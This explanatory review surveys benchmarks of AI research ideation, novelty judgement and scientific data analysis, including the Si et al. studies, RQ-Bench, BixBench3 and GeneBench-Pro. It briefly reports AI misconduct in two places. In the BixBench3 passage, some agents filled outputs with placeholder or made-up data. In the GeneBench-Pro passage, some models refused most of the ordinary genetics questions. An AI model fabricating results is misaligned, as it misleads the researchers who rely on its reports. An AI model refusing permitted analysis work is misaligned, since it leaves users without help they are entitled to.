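Only 5.8% of the system's hypotheses were hits, compared with 3.0% for a single prompt containing all the papers. Tao and colleagues put more weight on the share of topics with at least one hit, which was 72% (36 of 50) for their system and 30% (15 of 50) for the single prompt. This measure is a form of pass@k and depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each topic had about 17 hypotheses, each with an independent 5.8% chance of being a hit, the expected share would be 64%. The system can still be useful if a researcher can quickly discard the other 16 hypotheses, but the 72% is a poor measure of the quality of any single hypothesis.

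Some hits may also come from memorized training data. The system received only papers from before each hypothesis's date, but those dates go back to early 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data may include later work. Tao and colleagues put the training cut-offs of all their models in 2024 or earlier, but the only specific limit they give for Gemini 2.5 Flash is that its cut-off predates the second quarter of 2025. Under that looser limit, the training data could include three of their four example matches, which appeared in January or February 2025, but not the fourth, from February 2026. Running the system today and waiting a year for matches would rule out memorization for all the hypotheses.

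A hit also means only that someone pursued a similar idea, which may have turned out to be wrong. Tao and colleagues point out that a hypothesis with no match may be ahead of its field. In their results, greater novelty came with a lower hit rate. A version of the system that labeled each change in the literature produced hypotheses that a model judge rated as more original, but only 1.4% of them were hits. In that version, hypotheses prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions had a hit rate of 3.8%, compared with 0.8% for those prompted by contradictory findings. Tao and colleagues warn that uncritical use of such a system could steer researchers toward directions that are already popular. Developers who tuned a system for hits would also have an incentive to favor popular directions, and might produce a system that avoids contradictions in the literature, where a new hypothesis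 is often most needed.

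## Expert and model judgements of new research ideas

Evaluators can score a hypothesis against later papers only after somebody else has pursued the idea. To avoid the wait, they can ask experts to score a written proposal without telling them who wrote it, or have a model judge do the same, which costs far less. They can also compare the proposal with existing papers. The most expensive option is to carry out the idea and see how well it works.

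*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes several cheaper benchmarks. IdeaBench gives a model background papers and scores its hypothesis against a later target paper, so a good idea that differs from the published one loses marks, as in other hidden-answer tests. LiveIdeaBench gives the model very little context and has a panel of judges score a short idea. It needs no stored answer, but its scores depend on the judges' taste. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of model ideas with that of ideas in published papers. This can show when a model keeps proposing the same few ideas, which scoring each idea separately would miss.

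### Blind review of human and AI ideas

The founding experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It limited the ideas to new ways of prompting a language model, because researchers could later try these without much computing power.

Forty-nine of the researchers, mostly PhD students, each had ten days to write an idea on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors. Each earned $300, and the five best-rated ideas earned a further $1,000. Si and colleagues matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, so a preference for certain topics couldn't affect the result.

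The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It discarded duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The first author, Chenglei Si, picked a third group of ideas from the agent's output himself. He and the agent chose the same idea in only 17 of 49 cases.

Writing style could have revealed whether a person or a model wrote an idea, so all proposals followed one template, with fields for the problem, motivation, method, experiments and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were longer, though, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the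 human ones, and the extra detail might have impressed reviewers.

Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10. Twenty-four of them had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
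| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ideas, and the difference was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point. Reviewers rated human ideas as more feasible, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore support only the first half of the common summary that AI ideas are more novel but less feasible.

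The human participants did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The experiment therefore compared a researcher's typical idea with the agent's pick from about 200 distinct ones. That comparison is fair for someone deciding where to get ideas, since a model can produce hundreds cheaply, but it doesn't show how the best human ideas compare with the best model ideas.

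A reviewer's novelty score depends partly on what that reviewer has read. Only 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an earlier paper to argue that an idea wasn't new. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal that sounded new could score well even if it would be hard to carry out.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

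In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by humans and 24 by the agent. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received an idea at random, without learning its source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

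| Average score per idea | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, so the AI ideas lost their lead and ended up below the human ideas. The final human lead is significant on most measures if every review counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. With one data point per idea, none of the final differences is significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

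Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers' changes to the ideas explained why scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ones. Six AI ideas, and no human ones, called for people to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these ideas was to have a model play roles from different cultures. The first reviewers had been excited by the plan to have native speakers rate the results, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for lacking those ratings. When Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, scores still fell significantly further for the AI ideas.

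A better explanation is that the two sets of reviewers had different information. The first reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it, while the later reviewers could see the results. One AI-generated idea for making a model's replies more empathetic worked hardly better than telling the model to be empathetic. The later reviewers also noticed weak comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

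This doesn't fully explain the fall in novelty scores, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The later reviewers probably judged novelty more strictly once they had a full paper to read, and this lowered the scores of the AI ideas more than those of the human ones.

Chance may also have played a part. Before they were carried out, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all human ideas. If those differences were due to luck, they would tend to disappear when new reviewers scored the work. This could account for up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls, leaving about a point to explain.

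The ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting, so the study is weak evidence about how good current models' ideas are, but much better evidence about the grading method. Scores for written proposals overstated the quality of one kind of idea and not the other, so grading only the proposals would have led to the wrong conclusion about which ideas were more promising.

### Model judges and the novelty of research questions

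A model judge lacks the same information as an expert who reads a proposal, and may add its own biases. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) tested this with a benchmark called RQ-Bench. The benchmark uses research questions because someone can judge whether a question is new without also judging a method.

RQ-Bench has 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. A language model inferred these questions from each paper's contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. The models under test read some of the earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap.

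When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49.1%. Part of this preference comes from the test design, which compares the best of five GPT-5.5 questions with the authors' single question.

Two experts compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from the model, and mostly disagreed with the judges about which was less obvious.

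| Who compared the questions | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded as if they addressed a gap but were only small variations on one of the background papers. The judges could detect this when asked directly. On the same 50 pairs, they rated the authors' question as less tied to a single source 82% and 90% of the time. But they didn't mark a question down for narrowness when they scored its novelty.

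Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness strongly predicts the experts' verdicts, because the judges' narrowness ratings matched Expert 1's choice in 72% to 76% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Expert 1 and the judges both chose the authors' question most of the time, so they would have agreed on roughly 66% to 71% of pairs by chance. For Expert 2, agreement was 46% to 50%, slightly below the chance level.

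Changing the instructions gave clearer evidence of a bias toward narrow questions. With fewer constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, about as broad as the authors'. Its average originality score then fell from 2.39 to 1.90 and its non-obviousness score from 1.81 to 1.46, with the same model as the judge. Tuning a system to score well with this judge would push it toward the narrow questions that the experts complained about.

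RQ-Bench draws on the most-cited tenth of papers in each field, so the papers' own questions set a high standard. GPT-5.5's questions can lose to them without being worse than a typical researcher's. Selecting highly cited papers also means that the questions the judges failed to recognize had led to influential work.

### Can models tell what has been done before?

A model could be a poor judge of which ideas are interesting and still be good at spotting ideas that repeat earlier work, because checking novelty is largely a search problem.

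Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, test how well models assess the novelty of finished papers. They took 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a large NLP conference, and extracted what the reviewers had written about novelty. A model reads the authors' description of what is new and writes an assessment, sorted into positive, neutral and negative points. It then gets four scores. Relevance measures how well the assessment reflects the authors' claims, and coverage is the share of the reviewers' points that it also makes. Correctness compares the balance of opinion:

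correctness = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

*p*ᵢ is the share of the model's points in category *i* (positive, neutral or negative), and *t*ᵢ is the same share for the reviewers' points. If the reviewers' points are 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the model's are 90%, 10% and 0%, the absolute differences add up to 0.6 and correctness is 0.7. The model could get a perfect score by matching the reviewers' proportions even if all its criticisms were different from theirs, so this score is useful only alongside coverage. The fourth score, clarity, rewards sentences that share keywords with the introduction and are about 20 words or longer, which has little to do with clear thinking.

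Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. Models trained specifically on peer reviews often failed to follow instructions. But the task gives a model only the authors' own claims and none of the earlier literature, so it measures how well a model can imitate reviewers more than how well it can check a claim.

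Automated research systems search the literature, and most use a novelty check to decide which of their ideas to drop. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven such checks on two kinds of ideas. To see whether the checks catch repeats, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to disguise recent papers as new proposals. The mildest disguise only changed the voice, while the strongest started from a different theory and reordered the contributions. Each check could search a pool of up to 20 papers. It should reject a proposal when the pool included the original paper, and accept the same proposal when the original was removed.

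The other set contained 400 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 generated from 2025 papers. Another model judged that each idea included at least one contribution that appeared in later papers and none that appeared in earlier ones. A check that rejected these ideas would therefore have rejected ones that researchers went on to pursue.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected after removal of the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
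|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most of the checks that caught nearly every copy did so by rejecting a large share of all ideas. The two that never rejected a good idea rarely or never rejected any idea. CoI-Agent was the only existing check that did well at both catching copies and accepting good ideas. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist v2 had no clear pass-or-fail rule, so Liu and colleagues had to add one, which may explain some of the poor results.

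The last row is their own check, which splits a proposal into two or three claims and compares each with similar claims in earlier papers. A small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and the check converts the rating to a number *e* between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (full coverage). It then takes a weighted average, starting with the closest match:

coverage = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

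If the three closest matches scored 1, 0.5 and 0, coverage would be 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71, and the claim's novelty would be 0.29. A stronger model uses the results for all the claims to decide whether to reject the proposal. Without the claim-by-claim results, the model's false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. When the check instead rejected any proposal with one central claim that earlier work already covered, the rate rose to 56.8%. Most good research reuses some earlier work, so a check has to allow for that.

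ClaimNov and CoI-Agent perform about equally well on the disguised papers and later-published ideas once the statistics account for several proposals coming from the same source. The test is easier than real use because the original is in a pool of only 20 papers, while a researcher's agent has to search millions. Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals, which could favor any check that relies on that model.

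### Requiring a result that would refute the idea

Lit2Test, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, requires models to say what would prove their research proposals wrong. Vague proposals are easy to praise because nothing could refute them. In the benchmark, a model reads summaries of four related machine learning papers that leave some disagreement unresolved, then fills in six fields: the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis and a result that would refute it.

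In one example, the papers concern question answering over long documents. One reports that a model invents fewer facts if it first retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them. Another suggests that retrieving more text is enough. The winning proposal was to give both methods the same amount of retrieved text and count unsupported claims as that amount grew. If the reasoning step did not lower the count, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that the step helps. The losing proposal named no result that would count against its hypothesis, and it exceeded the allowed computing budget.

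Four models wrote proposals for 200 groups of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the proposals in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 1,200 pairs, 250 had no consistent winner when the order changed, and Wang and colleagues left these out of the main ranking. A second judge from a different developer produced the same ranking. Newer versions of all four models now exist, so the differences between the models are more useful than their ranking.

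The models' proposals differed little in falsifiability because almost all of them met the requirement. In 180 judgments examined more closely, the judge found a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and it was the sole deciding factor in one. The judge could recognize falsifiability, since it always preferred a sound proposal to a copy whose refuting result was obviously broken. The proposals differed more in whether the experiment was small and feasible and whether the chosen measurement could settle the question.

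A falsifiability score works better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank good models. In a separate test, asking models for a result that would refute their hypothesis mainly made the proposals easier to check and did not make them better. A model can also meet the requirement by naming a result that nobody expects to occur, so the test is unlikely to refute the hypothesis.

Three senior computer science undergraduates compared 90 of the pairs. Wang and colleagues report that the students' majority choice matched the judge's in 34 of 39 cases, or 87%. Those 39 exclude pairs where the judge's verdict changed or the students had no clear majority, so the figure describes the easier comparisons. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments.

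### Predicting which idea will turn out better

If a judge could predict results from a proposal, researchers could choose from hundreds of ideas without testing them all. In the founding study, Si and colleagues tried something similar while building their agent's ranking system. They rewrote 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, as project proposals, then asked models to pick the accepted paper from pairs in which the other had been rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

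Acceptance is an imperfect measure of how well an idea works, because conference reviewers also respond to the writing and the choice of topic. The submissions and decisions had also been public for months before that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes.

The same ranking system did much worse on the study's new ideas. Si and colleagues asked models to sort ideas that reviewers had placed in the top and bottom quarters into those two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 53.3% of the time when it compared ideas in pairs and 51.7% when it scored them directly. GPT-4o got 45.0% and 50.0%, and a reviewing agent from the AI Scientist project got 43.3%. With roughly 65 ideas, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so none is clearly different from guessing.

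No experts attempted the ICLR task, but their scores in the first study can be read as forecasts of the second study's results, and they were poor forecasts. An idea's scores before and after someone carried it out were only weakly correlated on most measures. For the AI ideas, the more exciting a proposal had seemed, the less exciting the finished project tended to be. The experts had also expected the AI ideas to be more effective by more than a point, but the results showed no such advantage.

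Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past experiments to predict which new ideas will work. But published papers mostly report methods that succeeded, so a model trained on them would get few examples of the plausible failures it most needs to recognize.

### How much human reviewers agree

Experts also disagree with one another, which is a point in defence of model judges. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two random halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53.3% is only slightly worse than the experts' result. Because the reviewers' scores were so noisy, even a perfect judge of quality would have agreed with them only some of the time.

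Agreement was also low in the other studies. Among the students who compared Lit2Test proposals, Krippendorff's α was 0.24 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance). The two RQ-Bench experts gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs, but they would have matched on about half by chance because both usually favored the authors.

Reviewers agreed more about complete papers than about the proposals. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021, another machine learning conference, and 71.9% for the ICLR papers. This fits the explanation for the AI ideas' fall, that a proposal leaves out much of what reviewers need. However, complete papers may also differ more in quality than the proposals did, which would make them easier to tell apart.

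The reply is right that one expert's score for one proposal is worth little, but that doesn't show that a model judge is just as good. Having more people score each idea averages out random disagreement but not a bias they share. In RQ-Bench, the two experts often disagreed about particular pairs, but both favored the authors' questions overall, while both models tended to favor the alternatives. Adding judges with the same bias would only make the result look more certain. There were only two experts, though, and a larger group might be more evenly divided.

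Experts can also share a bias. Seventy-nine of them rated AI ideas as more novel and exciting than human ideas, and averaging their scores didn't reveal that this enthusiasm would fade once results came in. That became clear only after researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, which took about 4,400 hours and was still too few to establish which group was better. Agents that run the experiments could greatly reduce this work, but a poor result might then be due to the agent rather than the idea.

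## Tests of analysing data to check a hypothesis

Agents can already test a hypothesis largely by themselves when the test only requires analysing existing data. The agent forms a claim, chooses an analysis that could refute it, runs the analysis, reads the result, revises the claim or the analysis, and repeats the process.

Suppose an agent is testing the claim that heat raises the activity of GENX, and it finds 3.1 times as much activity in heated yeast as in unheated yeast. It then notices that the lab processed all the heated samples on a Monday and most of the unheated ones on a Thursday. When it compares only Monday's samples, the ratio falls to 1.2. The first calculation ran without an error message, so the agent discovered that it had chosen the wrong comparison only because it looked at the data again.

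Testers can score the final conclusion, which catches a mistake at any step but doesn't show where it happened. They can also score the output of each step, but then they usually have to tell the agent which steps to take, because another valid method would give different outputs. DiscoveryBench (2024) and ScienceAgentBench (2025) were early benchmarks of data-driven discovery. Newer ones differ mainly in which parts of the discovery process they leave to the agent.

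### Questions and projects in four sciences

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), built from research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts broke the projects into 43 scenarios, which are tasks that recur in many projects, and assembled 1,125 questions about these scenarios. One project is to find new ways of making the malaria drug artemisinin. Its scenarios include predicting the product of a reaction and working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field.

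GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used quiz on graduate-level science. The best SDE scores were lower, at 0.75 in materials science (GPT-5), 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), and 0.60 in both chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and physics (GPT-5). Song and colleagues conclude that skill at quizzes doesn't guarantee skill at research. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, since any harder quiz would also lower the scores. Some SDE scenarios, such as inferring a metal atom's spin state from a structure, are nearly impossible without software, even for experts.

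The variation within a field is more informative. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backward from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) but only 0.23 on identifying structures from NMR data. The scores may not be on the same scale, because the scorer gives partial credit for a structure that resembles the true one. Even so, GPT-5's average alone would give a chemist a poor idea of when to trust the model.

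Models from different developers also made the same mistakes. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all missed the same four of 22 questions on making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, so a majority vote among them would not have helped. Song and colleagues collected the two most-missed questions from each scenario into a harder set of 86. Most models scored below 0.12 on it. GPT-5-pro, which cost 12 times as much, scored 0.224, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. Part of that lead may come from how the questions were selected, since they were ones the other leading models got wrong.

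In the project part of SDE, the model changes or combines candidates from a pool, a verifier called an oracle scores the new ones, and the best go into the next round. One of the eight projects is to find the transition metal complex (a metal atom with other molecules or ions attached) with the highest polarizability, meaning that its electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million possible complexes within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have had about a 0.007% chance of including it.

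Each proposal is a small hypothesis that the new complex will beat the earlier ones, and the oracle can refute it. But Song and colleagues chose the goal and the method of testing, so the model only proposed and revised complexes. The oracle is also a calculation or a simulation, so laboratory tests might not confirm its results.

### When question scores mislead

The models that did so well on this project did badly on the benchmark's ten questions about the same kind of complex. The four leading models answered an average of a quarter of them correctly.

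The oracle probably made up for gaps in the models' knowledge. A model needs only a rough idea of which changes tend to help in the project, because the oracle filters out the failures and the next round builds on the successes, whereas a question about a spin state requires the exact answer on the first attempt. The questions also covered other properties, such as spin and oxidation states, so a model could answer them badly and still have good intuitions about polarizability.

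The results were reversed for planning a synthesis, where none of the language models beat conventional planning software. A complete plan needs several reactions in a row, ending in chemicals a lab can buy, and a single invalid molecule breaks it. Small errors add up, as in Toolathlon's long tasks. With an independent 85% chance of success at each step, a five-step plan would succeed only 44% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, did best among the language models, partly because GPT-5 wrote more invalid molecules when it had to fit them into a route.

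In other projects, question scores were a better guide to performance. Models did well on both questions and projects in gene editing and protein design, and mostly badly on both in one area of physics. Eight projects, a handful of models and one search method are too few to measure how strong the link is, but they show that a question score can overstate or understate how well a model does on projects.

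### Repeating a published analysis

BixBench gives an agent a claim and asks it to do the analysis, whereas SDE's projects supply the test and ask for candidates. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes the benchmark's basic unit as a capsule containing a biological hypothesis or finding, the data, the analysis code, the conclusions and a set of questions. BixBench has 61 scenarios and 205 open-ended questions. In its multiple-choice version, a second model picks an option after reading the agent's answer and record of the analysis, so it could draw a conclusion that the agent never reached. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a stricter variant in which the second model sees only the agent's answer.

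*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the company Edison Scientific, requires much longer work. It gives agents the raw data from 20 published studies, with an average of 67 gigabytes per study. One study is about how a group of proteins that package DNA affects gene activity in fruit fly cells. The agent has to combine a map of where proteins sit on the DNA with measurements of test genes that researchers inserted at different places in the genome.

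The instructions specify the tools, settings and filters to use, and the agent must produce a set of result files for each study, 138 in total. A program scores each file against the published version, and a file passes if it scores at least 0.80. Experts helped set this threshold so that a passing file has the same biological meaning as the original.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 48% of files passing in an average study. Kimi K3 got 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 46%. With only 20 studies, these differences are far too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 5 scored only 41% because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

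Koch and colleagues found that agents did worse on long chains of analysis, with a pass rate of 36% for files one or two steps from the raw data and 24% for files further along. But the pass rate rose from 30% at the first step to 44% at the second, which errors building up along the chain can't explain. A first-step file, such as a huge table of gene counts, may differ from the published one in ways that barely affect the comparison calculated from it. Data size had a clearer effect, with agents averaging 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data and 34% to 37% on smaller ones.

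The worst attempts often ended early or repeated a failing command. Some contained placeholder or made-up data, which in real research would be far more harmful than a missing file. A model judge classified these failures, as in MCP-Atlas.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 doesn't test whether an agent can choose an analysis. Under BixBench3, the agent in the GENX example would have been told to compare samples from the same day.

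### Choosing the analysis

Li and Ho's *GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark of 129 problems in genetics and related fields. Each problem provides messy data and a quantity to estimate, and the agent must choose a method with almost no advice. Each has 3 to 13 points at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that expert reviewers thought a typical problem would take a person 20 to 40 hours.

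One problem concerns a disease caused by faults in an invented gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and then the chance is one in four. A woman of a given ancestry, such as African, has tested negative. The agent has to estimate the chance that she is a carrier anyway, and the risk to a child she has with a partner from a given list.

Some of the raw readings seem to show a missing piece of DRX1 but come from similar DNA elsewhere in the genome, so an agent that counts them finds too many carriers. An agent also has to count two markers on the same copy of a chromosome as one.

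Next the agent needs the test's sensitivity, the share of carriers it detects. If *c* is the share of people who are carriers, *s* is the sensitivity and there are no false positives, then

chance of being a carrier after a negative test = *c*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *cs*)

With made-up values of 10% carriers and 90% sensitivity, a person who tests negative has a 1.1% chance of being a carrier. At 70% sensitivity, the chance is 3.2%. In the DRX1 data, the test detects one type of fault poorly in people of African ancestry, so an agent that uses a single sensitivity for everyone will underestimate their risk.

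The last trap is in the list of partners. Only some partners have taken the test, and they aren't typical of the rest, so the agent has to adjust for who was tested. The correct answers are a 3.96% chance that the woman is a carrier and a 0.277% risk for the child. The child's risk is the woman's chance of being a carrier times the partner's chance times one quarter, so the partners' average chance must be about 28%.

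Li and Ho simulated all the data so that they would know the right answer, as with a planted rule. They checked that reasonable variations in method pass and that plausible mistakes fail by a clear margin. The drawback is that every trap is deliberate, unlike the faults in real datasets. The prompt also tells the agent, falsely, that the data came from a real experiment.

In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 28.7% of attempts per problem. Comparing three models' results with their BixBench3 scores suggests that choosing an analysis and carrying it out are separate skills.

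| Model | BixBench3 (method given) | GeneBench-Pro (agent chooses the method) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 16.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46% | 4.6% |

The columns use different scoring rules, so only comparisons within a column mean much. The three models are about equal with instructions, but without instructions Sol passes six times as often as GLM 5.2. OpenAI built the second benchmark, so the problems could favour OpenAI's models for reasons unrelated to judgment. However, OpenAI used GPT models to find problems that were too easy and make them harder, which should have put GPT models at a disadvantage.

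Li and Ho read the models' explanations and concluded that weaker models often notice a warning sign in the data but don't change the analysis. In a problem about a drug's effect on survival, a patient's biomarker readings influence when treatment starts, and treatment changes later readings. GPT-5.5 used a standard survival model that ignores this feedback. Sol excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug and reweighted the rest to correct for the feedback. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, thought that most agents failed earlier, by not being cautious enough about faults in the data. Both problems could be common, since an agent may overlook one fault and notice another without acting on it.

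More reasoning raised Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro from 3.7% with reasoning turned off to 22.5% at the medium setting and 28.7% at the maximum. But on SDE's questions, GPT-5 gained little from the medium to the high setting except in chemistry, and Song and colleagues suggested that extra reasoning was bringing diminishing returns for discovery. The GeneBench-Pro results are a reason to doubt that this holds for agents that can run code and check their work.

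In June, OpenAI predicted that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of the year. In September it reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for Sol, so the prediction looks too optimistic. Sol scored 3.6 points higher than it had in June, and OpenAI didn't explain why, so Astra's 4.8-point lead looks modest. OpenAI left out the Claude Fable models because they refuse most of the questions.

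### A much larger jump on Terminal-Bench-Science

Astra's gain over Sol was far larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks come from scientists' own research. Version 0.1, from August 2026, has 70 tasks that Terminal-Bench's team and outside researchers selected from 920 proposals. The table compares OpenAI's September figures with the October leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*.

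| Model | OpenAI | Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The two sources' scores for Fable 5.1 differ by almost 13 points, much more than the leaderboard's margin of error of about three points. Neither source explains the difference, so Astra's lead over that model could be 12 or 28 points.

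OpenAI lists Astra at 96.0% and Sol at 94.6% on the GPQA-Diamond quiz, a gap of only 1.4 points, although the two models are more than 40 points apart on research tasks. This supports Song and colleagues' argument about quizzes better than their own comparison did, because it doesn't depend on which test is harder.

The jump from Sol to Astra probably overstates the difference in ability, though. The maintainers calibrated the tasks to be hard for Sol and Opus 5. A new model that was no better overall would tend to score higher because it fails on different tasks.

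One astronomy task covers nearly the whole cycle of forming and testing a hypothesis. The agent analyses the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and estimates how much of its pattern came from gravitational waves. It then receives a second set of data that the standard model doesn't fit. It must work out what is wrong with the model and design an extension that removes the resulting bias. An Earth science task leaves less to the agent, which must sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written rules.

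Other tasks don't involve data, such as proving a theorem in a form that a program can check. Astra solved 80% of attempts in the mathematical sciences but about 59% in the life and physical sciences, so its overall score slightly overstates how well it analyses data. Like Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark uses tests to check what the agent produces. Its maintainers want agents to carry out demanding technical work so that scientists have more time to form hypotheses and interpret results.

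### Hypotheses and self-checks during an analysis

LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* describes what an agent does when a result looks suspicious, which pass rates don't show. It draws on 4,674 recorded attempts, mostly at tasks from the company's own benchmarks. LatchBio sells software for analyzing biological data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

On long tasks in spatial biology, which studies where in a tissue different genes are active, Claude Opus 5 passed 25.0% of attempts. Sol passed 38.9% and Opus 4.8 passed 11.1%. Opus 5 sometimes ran out of time while waiting for a background job that had died, but this explains little of its gap with Sol. When LatchBio excluded attempts without an answer, Opus 5's pass rate rose only to 27.8%.

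Some of Opus 5's checking was good scientific practice. In one attempt it wrote a 36-stage analysis, in which about a dozen stages were unrequested checks. It tested an apparent excess of one type of immune cell in two other ways and rejected it, because the "cells" were pairs of cells that the instrument had measured as one.

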